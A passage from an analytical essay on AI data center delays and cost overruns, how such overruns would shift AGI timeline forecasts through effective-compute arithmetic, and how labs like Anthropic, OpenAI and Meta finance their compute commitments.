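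The companies that build or rent the sites have an even stronger interest in saying that their projects are going well. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, and three other companies told the Financial Times that their projects were on schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Nebius's New Jersey site was supposed to have 100 MW by the end of 2025, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that it had about 25 MW in mid-December.

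A project can be late and still be fast. The developer of the same site planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months and took ten or eleven, a delay of at least 150 percent but still very fast for the industry. A competitor that started at the same time, planned to take two years and took two years would have met its schedule but opened more than a year later.

### What had happened by late 2026

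Construction continued to speed up during 2026. The main North American markets had 10.9 GW of capacity by mid-year, only 1.4 percent of it vacant, according to Vincent (2026), an article on the real estate firm CBRE's figures. At the end of 2024 they had 6.9 GW. If CBRE counted the same markets both times, builders added about 2.7 GW a year between those dates, roughly 50 percent more than in 2024.

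That growth is compatible with widespread delays. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported in September that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, were threatening even prominent projects backed by large technology companies. Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online. According to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026), the analytics firm Orennia estimated after the November midterm elections that another 191 GW of planned capacity was at risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Both figures are about plans, so they have the same weakness as Sightline's.

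The best public evidence on actual construction comes from Epoch AI. According to its *AI data centers* database, last updated on November 23, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is faster than the 32 months in Ansar's example, but the figure covers only the first part of each site and doesn't show whether that part opened on time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that large sites open in stages and that companies often don't say when each stage is due.

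Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images and permits. It usually assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but if the cooling and power equipment isn't in place yet, it waits for evidence of that equipment. Its estimates of a site's power could be off by a factor of two, but they were within a factor of 1.5 wherever it could check them. The sample also overrepresents fast projects, because a campus that broke ground in 2025 and takes three years to build can't be among the finished ones yet.

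The forecasters disagree most clearly about a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is building for OpenAI. In June Oracle told investors it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect no power there until 2029. The site depends on a gas pipeline that was refused a route across state land and now faces a full federal review. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, projects that the campus will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2028. If SemiAnalysis is right, Epoch AI's projection is too early, and Oracle's date is too early by at least a year and a half.

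### Are they over budget?

None of these counts of late data centers includes final costs. Some prices have risen. Ansar and colleagues report that transformers cost two to three times as much as before 2020, and Knuhtsen and colleagues mention inflated wages and housing costs for workers at a site in Abilene, Texas. But a developer who made a budget in 2025 already knew about most of the increase in transformer prices, so only a further, unexpected increase would be an overrun.

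Construction overruns also have a limited effect on a data center's total cost, because most of the money goes to computing equipment. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a 200 MW campus, the buildings, cooling and power infrastructure account for $2.6 billion of the $8.2 billion total. If the equipment arrives at the agreed price and the rest overruns by 31 percent, like an ordinary power plant, the campus overruns by 10 percent. Even with the 122 percent average for nuclear plants, the total overrun would be 39 percent.

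A delay could cost as much as a construction overrun if the chips have already arrived. Chips and equipment worth $5.6 billion that last five years lose about $93 million in value each month. Eight idle months would therefore waste about $750 million, or 9 percent of the campus's cost. An owner who can postpone delivery or install the chips elsewhere avoids most of that loss.

Ansar told Fierce Network that a three-month delay can wipe out a data center's net present value, which is today's value of its future income minus its costs. This is plausible only for projects with thin margins. If investors require a 10 percent annual return, receiving all the income three months late lowers its present value by about 2.4 percent. That would eliminate the profit on an $8.2 billion campus if its expected income was worth $8.4 billion, but not if it was worth $10 billion.

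## How much would overruns change a forecast of when AGI arrives?

If compute cost 50 percent more than expected and labs kept to their planned budgets, they would reach any given amount of compute about three months late at the recent rate of growth. If spending had stopped rising, they would be about a year late. Both delays are small next to the uncertainty in the forecasts. In the first eight months of 2026, one well-known forecaster moved his date for fully automated coding two years earlier. An end to spending growth would also delay AGI far more than any likely overrun would.

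### From money to capability

Many AGI forecasts rest on "effective compute", which combines how much hardware a lab can use with how well it uses it:

effective compute = (spending ÷ price of compute) × algorithmic efficiency

A training method that halves the compute needed for the same result doubles algorithmic efficiency, which helps the lab as much as doubling its hardware would. In this formula, an overrun is a higher price of compute.

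Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, reports that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises 1.49-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

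The fivefold rate is less certain than it looks because, as Kaplan wrote, outsiders have often overestimated training compute. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

A forecaster also has to say how much effective compute AGI requires. Early forecasters Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and predicted that AGI would arrive when computers could match that speed. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI to match the brain, and allowed for better algorithms. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

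The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts its forecast from what AI systems can already do. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a lab's entire coding staff. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI improves itself without human help.

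The first version of the model estimated how much effective compute an automated coder needs by extrapolating the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) added two alternative methods. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up a lab's engineers, and the other extrapolates AI revenue. All three methods gave similar dates.

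The dates still depend heavily on guesses. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one parameter of the original model could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

### From overrun to delay

Suppose a lab's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and compute turns out to cost k times as much as planned. An overrun of 50 percent means that k is 1.5. With a fixed budget, the lab always has 1/k of the compute it expected:

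planned compute after t years = C × g^t

actual compute after t years = C × g^t ÷ k

The lab reaches the planned amount once its compute has grown by a further factor of k. If that takes d years, then g^d = k, so:

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

The table gives the delay in months for three growth rates. The first, fivefold, is Epoch AI's trend for training compute. The second, 2.5-fold, is how fast the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing. The third applies if spending stays flat and only chips improve.

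| Overrun | Compute grows 5× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| 100% | 5.2 | 9.1 | 20.9 |

The top two rows are the most realistic because they match the 200-megawatt campus with an ordinary construction overrun and Oracle's premium on renewed chip rentals. Overruns of that size would delay reaching a compute threshold by three to six weeks at the recent growth rate, or by three to six months if spending stays flat.

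These figures assume that the lab doesn't raise its budget to cover the overrun. A lab that pays the extra 50 percent gets its compute on time. The figures also assume that the price stays 50 percent above plan. If the price returns to the planned level, the lab catches up. If it rises further above plan every year, the lab's compute grows more slowly and the delay keeps getting longer.

To change the forecast, an overrun must also be one the forecaster hasn't already counted. Epoch AI calculates chip performance per dollar from the prices buyers paid, so a forecast that extends its trend already reflects past price surprises. A forecast that relies on a company's announced budget and expected prices is more exposed to overruns.

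The delay under flat spending depends on how quickly chips improve. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for the annual gain in performance per dollar is 36 to 66 percent, so a 50 percent overrun would cause a delay of 10 to 16 months. The gains are also uneven. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

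A spending freeze would also take a few years to have its full effect on a company that owns its chips. Suppose the company had been quadrupling the compute it bought each year, then froze its budget. If it retired no old chips, its total compute would still more than double in the first year of the freeze and grow by 66 percent in the third.

The freeze would cause a much longer delay than the overrun. A lab that needs 100 times its present compute would reach that level in 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth, but would need 11.5 years if only chips improve. Losing that growth adds more than eight years, and a 50 percent overrun adds one more. Forecasters should first consider how long spending will keep rising.

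Analysts expect hyperscaler capex to level off after 2027, but spending by the frontier labs hasn't levelled off yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The two companies can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if worldwide spending more than doubled every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

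When compute is growing quickly, construction delays can matter more than high prices. If compute were growing fivefold a year and every data center opened eight months later than a forecaster had assumed, the effect would be the same as if compute cost nearly three times as much.

### Can better algorithms make up the difference?

Algorithms have recently improved about as fast as compute has grown. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a training recipe and differ in compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a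 given capability falls about sixfold a year.

If that progress continued whatever happened to compute, it would shorten the delay from an overrun. Calling the yearly gain from algorithms a, the formula becomes:

delay in years = ln k ÷ (ln g + ln a)

With a equal to 6, a 50 percent overrun delays AGI by about six weeks with fivefold growth in compute. With flat spending, the delay is a little over two months instead of a year. But Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year, depending mostly on the family of models used for comparison. Over that range, the delay with flat spending falls from a year to about one month.

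Algorithms would also probably not keep improving at the same rate without more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many innovations improve efficiency mainly at large scale. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers have gained far less. Such innovations can look modest in small experiments, so a lab short of compute might never discover them.

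*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while a lab has enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stagnate, however good the algorithms became. The paper also suggests that algorithmic gains may have depended on compute because researchers expected it to keep growing and so concentrated on methods that work at large scale. If so, a shortage would lead them to look for other methods.

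Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that the compute available for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. They write the rate of improvement as:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The exponent β makes new ideas harder to find as old ones accumulate, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

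Under this assumption, algorithmic progress no longer shortens the delay caused by an overrun. A lab with two thirds of its planned compute can train only smaller models and runs fewer experiments, so its algorithms eventually fall as many months behind schedule as its compute. The delay is again ln k ÷ ln g, as in the table.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, which fits the theory, but they don't consider two families decisive. They also applied their model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. OpenAI has changed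 its spending plans several times since, so the dates are mainly illustrative.

With flat spending, a 50 percent overrun would delay AGI by two months to a year. The upper half of that range seems more likely if spending stays flat for a long time, since labs would gradually run out of ideas they can test cheaply.

### What could a national project buy?

The same formula gives the time that extra compute would save. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates what the US government could achieve by pooling the country's AI chips and spending as large a share of GDP as it once spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. At their peaks, these programs cost 0.4 and 0.8 percent of GDP, respectively, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today.

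Berg and Ho concluded that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and two years ahead of the trend. They estimated the compute in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Extrapolating Nvidia's American sales gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, but gas plants to supply it might cost only $8 billion, so chips would be a tighter limit than electricity.

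The five American hyperscalers are on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, over three times the Apollo figure, so a national project is no longer needed to supply the money, but it could still help by pooling chips. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's chips under one organization would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, which is about a year of growth if compute grows fourfold annually.

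An overrun that doubled the project's price would take six months off its two-year lead, assuming fourfold annual growth. Berg and Ho acknowledge that demand from the project itself could push up chip prices, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Scaling up so quickly would also leave little time for the trial runs that usually come before a very large one. A government project would have an official budget that a legislature votes on every year, an arrangement that helped end the Super Collider.

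### Do AGI dates suffer from the planning fallacy?

AI researchers have a reputation for predicting AGI too early. Hans Moravec, for example, predicted in 1988 that it would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like non-experts', and those that had already failed were similar to those whose dates hadn't yet passed.

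Other early dates have held up better. Kurzweil has predicted AGI by 2029 since 1999, and Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of AGI by 2028. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record for forecasts that start from compute. But neither date has arrived, and people are more likely to remember the old predictions that now look plausible.

Some more recent forecasts seem to have put AGI too late. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which added the automation of AI research to Cotra's approach, originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and the same model with updated data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

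The AI Futures Project's forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the quantities they could measure were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and by July they put the figure at about 75 percent. At 75 percent, each step takes a third longer than predicted. Growth in compute, however, was mostly on pace.

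That miss partly resembles the engineer's budget for the ten-part telescope. The scenario described the most likely year, and its authors' median dates were somewhat later. AGI could arrive decades after the most likely date but only a little before it, so the median falls later. Eli Lifland's forecast in August gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent by October 2070.

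In December 2025 the group replaced its model with one that predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. About one year of the change came from expecting slower growth in compute and staff. In 2026 the group shifted its forecasts back to earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027.

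The largest revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 percent. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

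This record doesn't fit the planning fallacy well, since planners prone to it should have to keep postponing their dates. But the record contains only revised forecasts, and the new dates could still prove too early. The November revision relies heavily on one estimate, for which METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible. It was also published quickly and came with a warning about possible modeling errors.

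Since August, the AI Futures Project has also made its forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Readers can easily miss this condition, and anyone who treats the dates as unconditional predictions makes the same mistake as a sponsor who budgets as if everything will go according to plan.

The comparison with telescopes and railways has limits. AGI has no fixed design, so a lab whose approach fails can try another, while NASA had to make James Webb's mirror work. It is also unclear what counts as AGI. AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

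AGI also lacks an approval date from which to measure a delay. AI progress has been slower than in the April 2025 scenario but faster than in the December 2025 model. A critic can choose either as the baseline, much as the telescope's opponents and its press office each chose theirs.

The most important difference is that AI can speed up its own development, which a half-built telescope can't do. At 1.7 times the historical pace, a year of work produces more than 20 months of progress. That gain of about eight months is more than twice the delay from a 50 percent overrun at current growth rates. Compute limits this gain too, because AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. In METR's simpler model, the scenarios with the fastest automation leave each human or AI coder with much less compute in 2030 than today, so a chip shortage would slow research as well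 as training.

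## How do cost errors affect the way AI labs raise money?

A 20 percent overrun can double the cash a data center's owners must find, because lenders often supply most of the original budget and don't have to supply more. Contracts that the companies signed years earlier determine who pays, whereas the fate of a public project depends on the legislature's next vote. In late 2026 investors bought $119.5 billion of shares in Anthropic, while OpenAI had to cut its fundraising target by a third. Private investors clearly distinguish between companies, but there is much less evidence that they make cost estimates more accurate.

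### Where the money comes from

A national science project usually has one main funder. Congress voted on the Super Collider's budget every year and could end the project by refusing to fund it. AI labs and their suppliers raise money from many sources, and no single investor decides on the whole plan.

| Source of money | What the provider gets | Who usually pays for a cost error |
|---|---|---|
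| Yearly appropriation | A public project | Taxpayers, unless legislators cut or cancel it |
| Equity (shares) | Part of any profit | The owners, who earn less or sell more shares |
| Cloud contract with fixed payments | Payment even for unused capacity | The cloud company if building costs rise, the lab if demand falls |
| Lease or joint venture | Rent or part ownership | Whoever the contract names |
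| Project debt | Interest and repayment before the owners earn anything | The owners first, then the lenders |

Project debt often comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. The borrower is usually a special-purpose company that owns only the project, so lenders normally can't claim the parent company's other assets.

These sources have become important because the hyperscalers can no longer pay for all their investment themselves. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that in 2026 the five largest will, for the first time, spend more on capex than their operations bring in. An earlier draft of his paper cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed from 2025 to 2028, including about $800 billion of private credit.

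OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not finance large campuses alone, so they mostly rent from companies that can. Those companies' lenders look closely at who the customer is. CoreWeave borrows against its customer contracts, and one of its loans covers 90 percent of costs for one class of contract and 75 percent for another, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The customers are reportedly Microsoft for the first class and OpenAI for the second. If so, CoreWeave has to put in two and a half times as much of its own money to serve OpenAI as it does to serve Microsoft.

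Suppliers also help their customers borrow. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a $6.3 billion deal in 2025 in which Nvidia agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported in June 2026 that investors were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would guarantee part of their later value. Augment could not confirm that the deal had closed.

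### Who bears the risk at Hyperion

Meta is developing Hyperion, a data center campus of about 2 gigawatts, in Louisiana. Meta first owned all of it, then sold 80 percent to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. In October 2025 the joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion, about 90 percent of the project's planned $30 billion cost.

Meta doesn't owe that money directly. High Yield Harry explains in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout* that Meta will pay rent from June 2029, and the special-purpose company will use the rent to repay its creditors. The rating agency S&P therefore rated the debt only one notch below Meta's own.

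Meta agreed to five successive four-year leases but can leave at the end of any of them. If it left, the owners would sell the property, and Meta would have to cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?*, the guarantee covers the first 16 years. That period should include every date on which Meta could leave early. *Study*, from findvalue23's investment newsletter, summarizes the terms for overruns and delays.

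| What goes wrong | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Construction runs up to 5 percent over budget | The joint venture, presumably |
| Construction costs more than that | Meta |
| The campus opens late | Meta, which pays full rent and gets credits back gradually |
| Meta needs less computing | Meta, through its rent or the guarantee |
| Meta can't pay | The lenders and Blue Owl |

If Hyperion went 20 percent over a $30 billion budget, the overrun would be $6 billion. The joint venture would pay $1.5 billion and Meta would pay $4.5 billion, so Meta would bear at least three quarters of the overrun though it owns only a fifth of the campus.

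Under this arrangement, the debt carries 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow in its own name. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra cost at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps both the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet, even though it will certainly have to honor one or the other. Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments across the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion was off their balance sheets.

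In July 2026 Meta raised its planned investment in its Hyperion data center campus to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*). That total doesn't show how much of the increase will pay for extra capacity and how much will cover overruns. Meta is using a financing structure similar to Hyperion's for its El Paso data center, where BlackRock is raising $12 billion of debt and will own 80 percent of the site (Stanciuc, 2026, *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*).

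### How debt magnifies an overrun

A developer without a tenant like Meta has to absorb more of the risk. Suppose it plans a campus for $40 billion, with $32 billion of debt and $8 billion of equity. The cost rises by 20 percent to $48 billion, and the lenders refuse to add anything. The owners now need $16 billion, twice what they planned:

increase in equity needed = overrun ÷ equity's share of the budget = 20% ÷ 20% = 100%

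| Overrun | No debt | 40% debt | 80% debt | 90% debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 100% | 200% |
| 31% | 31% | 52% | 155% | 310% |

The 40 percent column matches Morgan Stanley's forecast for the whole AI buildout. But companies tend to buy the chips with their own money and borrow for the buildings and power equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh expects debt of 70 to 80 percent on the buildings and power equipment, so construction overruns occur in the part of the project with the most debt.

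Delay has a similar effect. At 7 percent interest, roughly what CoreWeave expects to pay on its next loan, $32 billion of debt accrues about $187 million of interest a month. Opening eight months late would add $1.5 billion of interest, equal to 19 percent of the original equity.

The owners may also refuse to pay for an overrun even when finishing makes sense, a problem economists call debt overhang. Suppose they have spent $40 billion, need another $8 billion, and expect the finished campus to be worth $36 billion. Finishing would create far more value than it costs, but the lenders have first claim on $32 billion, so the owners would put in $8 billion and get back $4 billion.

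The lenders could take over the campus, pay the $8 billion and recover $28 billion of their $32 billion. A cost overrun on a privately financed project may therefore change who owns it without stopping it, whereas no other buyer wanted the Super Collider's half-dug tunnel. But the takeover could take months, which would delay the lab waiting for the chips.

### What flexibility costs

A lab can protect itself from its forecasting errors by ordering in phases, paying for options or signing shorter contracts. Each of these costs more when competitors are growing quickly.

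Phased orders let a lab stop after the first building if costs are higher or demand is lower than expected. Similarly, Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens, according to Bryant (2026) in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*. This limits the number of chips that sit idle if construction is late. But a lab that waits for better information gets its compute later, and when compute is growing quickly, a six-month delay can set it back more than a large cost overrun would.

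An option reserves capacity for a fee. Suppose a lab has an even chance of needing an extra gigawatt, which rents for $10 billion a year:

| Contract | Cost if the lab needs it | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Option with a $2 billion fee | $12 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion |

The option is cheaper on average, but if AI demand is strong, the lab pays 20 percent more than a competitor that committed in advance. A supplier with more customers than capacity may not sell an option, or may charge more than $5 billion for it, which would make the firm commitment cheaper.

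Shorter or cancellable contracts also have a drawback, because the supplier may be able to leave too. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either company can cancel it (Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). This lets Anthropic stop paying if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX look for a customer who pays more if demand rises.

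Anthropic has a different kind of protection in its $44.6 billion contract with Nscale, a British data center company. Bryant reports that Anthropic may be able to leave without penalty if Nscale delivers late. Nscale would then bear the financial cost of the delay, but Anthropic would still have to find the missing compute elsewhere. Buying from several suppliers makes that easier, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that it gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has.

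### Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches

Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. To make its revenue more certain, Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending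 over several years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around roughly the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, meaning it expects to do better nine times in ten. Its signed commitments seem consistent with that. They average about $106 billion a year through 2030, while its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Revenue grew more than twelvefold in the past year and would have to rise only another 56 percent to match the average commitment. But revenue at that level would leave nothing for staff or other costs, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts.

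Anthropic also has a large reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, reported a loss of more than $80 billion for 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the shares rose in value.

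Anthropic's public offering closed on November 20. The company had first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it sell 1.127 billion at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). It received $91.6 billion before fees, and seven suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of shares (Anthropic, 2026). With the cash it already had, this comes to roughly $250 billion, more than half of what the company owes through 2030.

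OpenAI relies more on partners and on future growth. The spending in its July plan averages nearly five times its expected revenue for 2026. Some of that planned spending is probably easier to change than Anthropic's signed contracts, so the two ratios aren't equivalent.

OpenAI's partners also bear some of the cost of its delays. Oracle, which is due to lease the New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI, issued a notice of force majeure, a claim that events outside its control excuse a delay. Bryant writes that Oracle may be able to defer its rent but still seems to owe the project's financiers some payments. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts, much of it for OpenAI, but none of its data centers is operating yet. If such a partner ran out of money, OpenAI would lose capacity even if it hadn't overspent.

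| In early December 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest share sale | $117.6 billion received, before fees | Up to $20 billion sought, cut from $30 billion |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion target, cut from at least $1.4 trillion |
| Public offering | Completed in November | Expected in the first half of 2027 |

OpenAI lowered its targets after investors showed less interest than it expected. In September, Altman had called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The company raised $122 billion in March, so it isn't about to run out of cash, but $20 billion would cover less than half of the $45 billion it expects to burn this year. Anthropic's valuation comes from *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026), and OpenAI's figures come from *OpenAI Delays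 IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Are investors stricter than legislatures?

OpenAI's smaller round is the clearest sign that investors can restrain a lab. It was part of a wider shortage of capital, which *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) described in early November. S&P had lowered its outlook on Meta's credit from stable to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertainty about capital spending. A large European bank was close to its limit on lending to technology companies. Hyperscalers' shares fell after the companies announced plans to keep spending heavily. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer bond investors large concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

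Investors had reason to be cautious. The research firm Gartner estimated that data center owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, but expected AI to bring in at most $3.6 trillion.

But capital was scarce mainly for weaker borrowers. Bank of America's analysts said it remained ample for companies with good credit and for projects guaranteed by suppliers, and Anthropic's enlarged offering less than three weeks later supports their view. Even Anthropic had to accept a lower valuation than some people expected. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

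Scarce capital can also lead companies to raise money sooner. When Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, a committee of its board reasoned that the company had enough for its current needs but should act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital". Unlike a legislature, which can wait a year if it doubts a project, a company that waits may lose the money to its competitors.

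Investors also have little reason to examine a project's budget if somebody else guarantees the project. PREA Quarterly (2026) observes that investors price the Hyperion bonds more like US government debt than like an investment in AI. They are judging Meta's ability to pay, so a 20 percent error in the construction estimate would hardly affect them. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that lenders who plan to sell their loans to other investors may check them less carefully, and cites early evidence that this is happening with data center mortgages.

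Shareholders may have little power over the founders. At Anthropic, the founders control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and the suppliers' shares have almost no voting rights, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust can appoint most of the board, but its purpose is to balance profit with the company's public mission. An investor who thinks the compute plan is too ambitious can sell shares but can't outvote the founders.

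Founders and other shareholders can gain from a plan that is too ambitious if lenders bear part of the loss. Suppose a lab owes $500 billion. A cautious plan would make it worth $1.2 trillion for certain, leaving $700 billion for shareholders. A bold plan has a 20 percent chance of making it worth $5 trillion and an 80 percent chance of making it worthless. The bold plan makes the lab worth less on average, $1 trillion, but leaves shareholders with more, an average of $900 billion, because they can't lose more than their shares. Careful lenders would charge more for this risk or restrict the lab's choices.

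Legislators may protect a project for its local jobs, but legislatures also have auditors who publish their findings. GAO warned about the Super Collider's accounts while it was still under construction. No public auditor compares a private data center's first budget with its final cost, so outsiders can't test whether private finance produces better estimates. The closest evidence is RAND's study of 44 plants, in which private companies badly underestimated costs even when spending their own money. Investors seem better at refusing money to weak borrowers than at correcting the estimates of strong ones.

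### Would the government rescue a lab?

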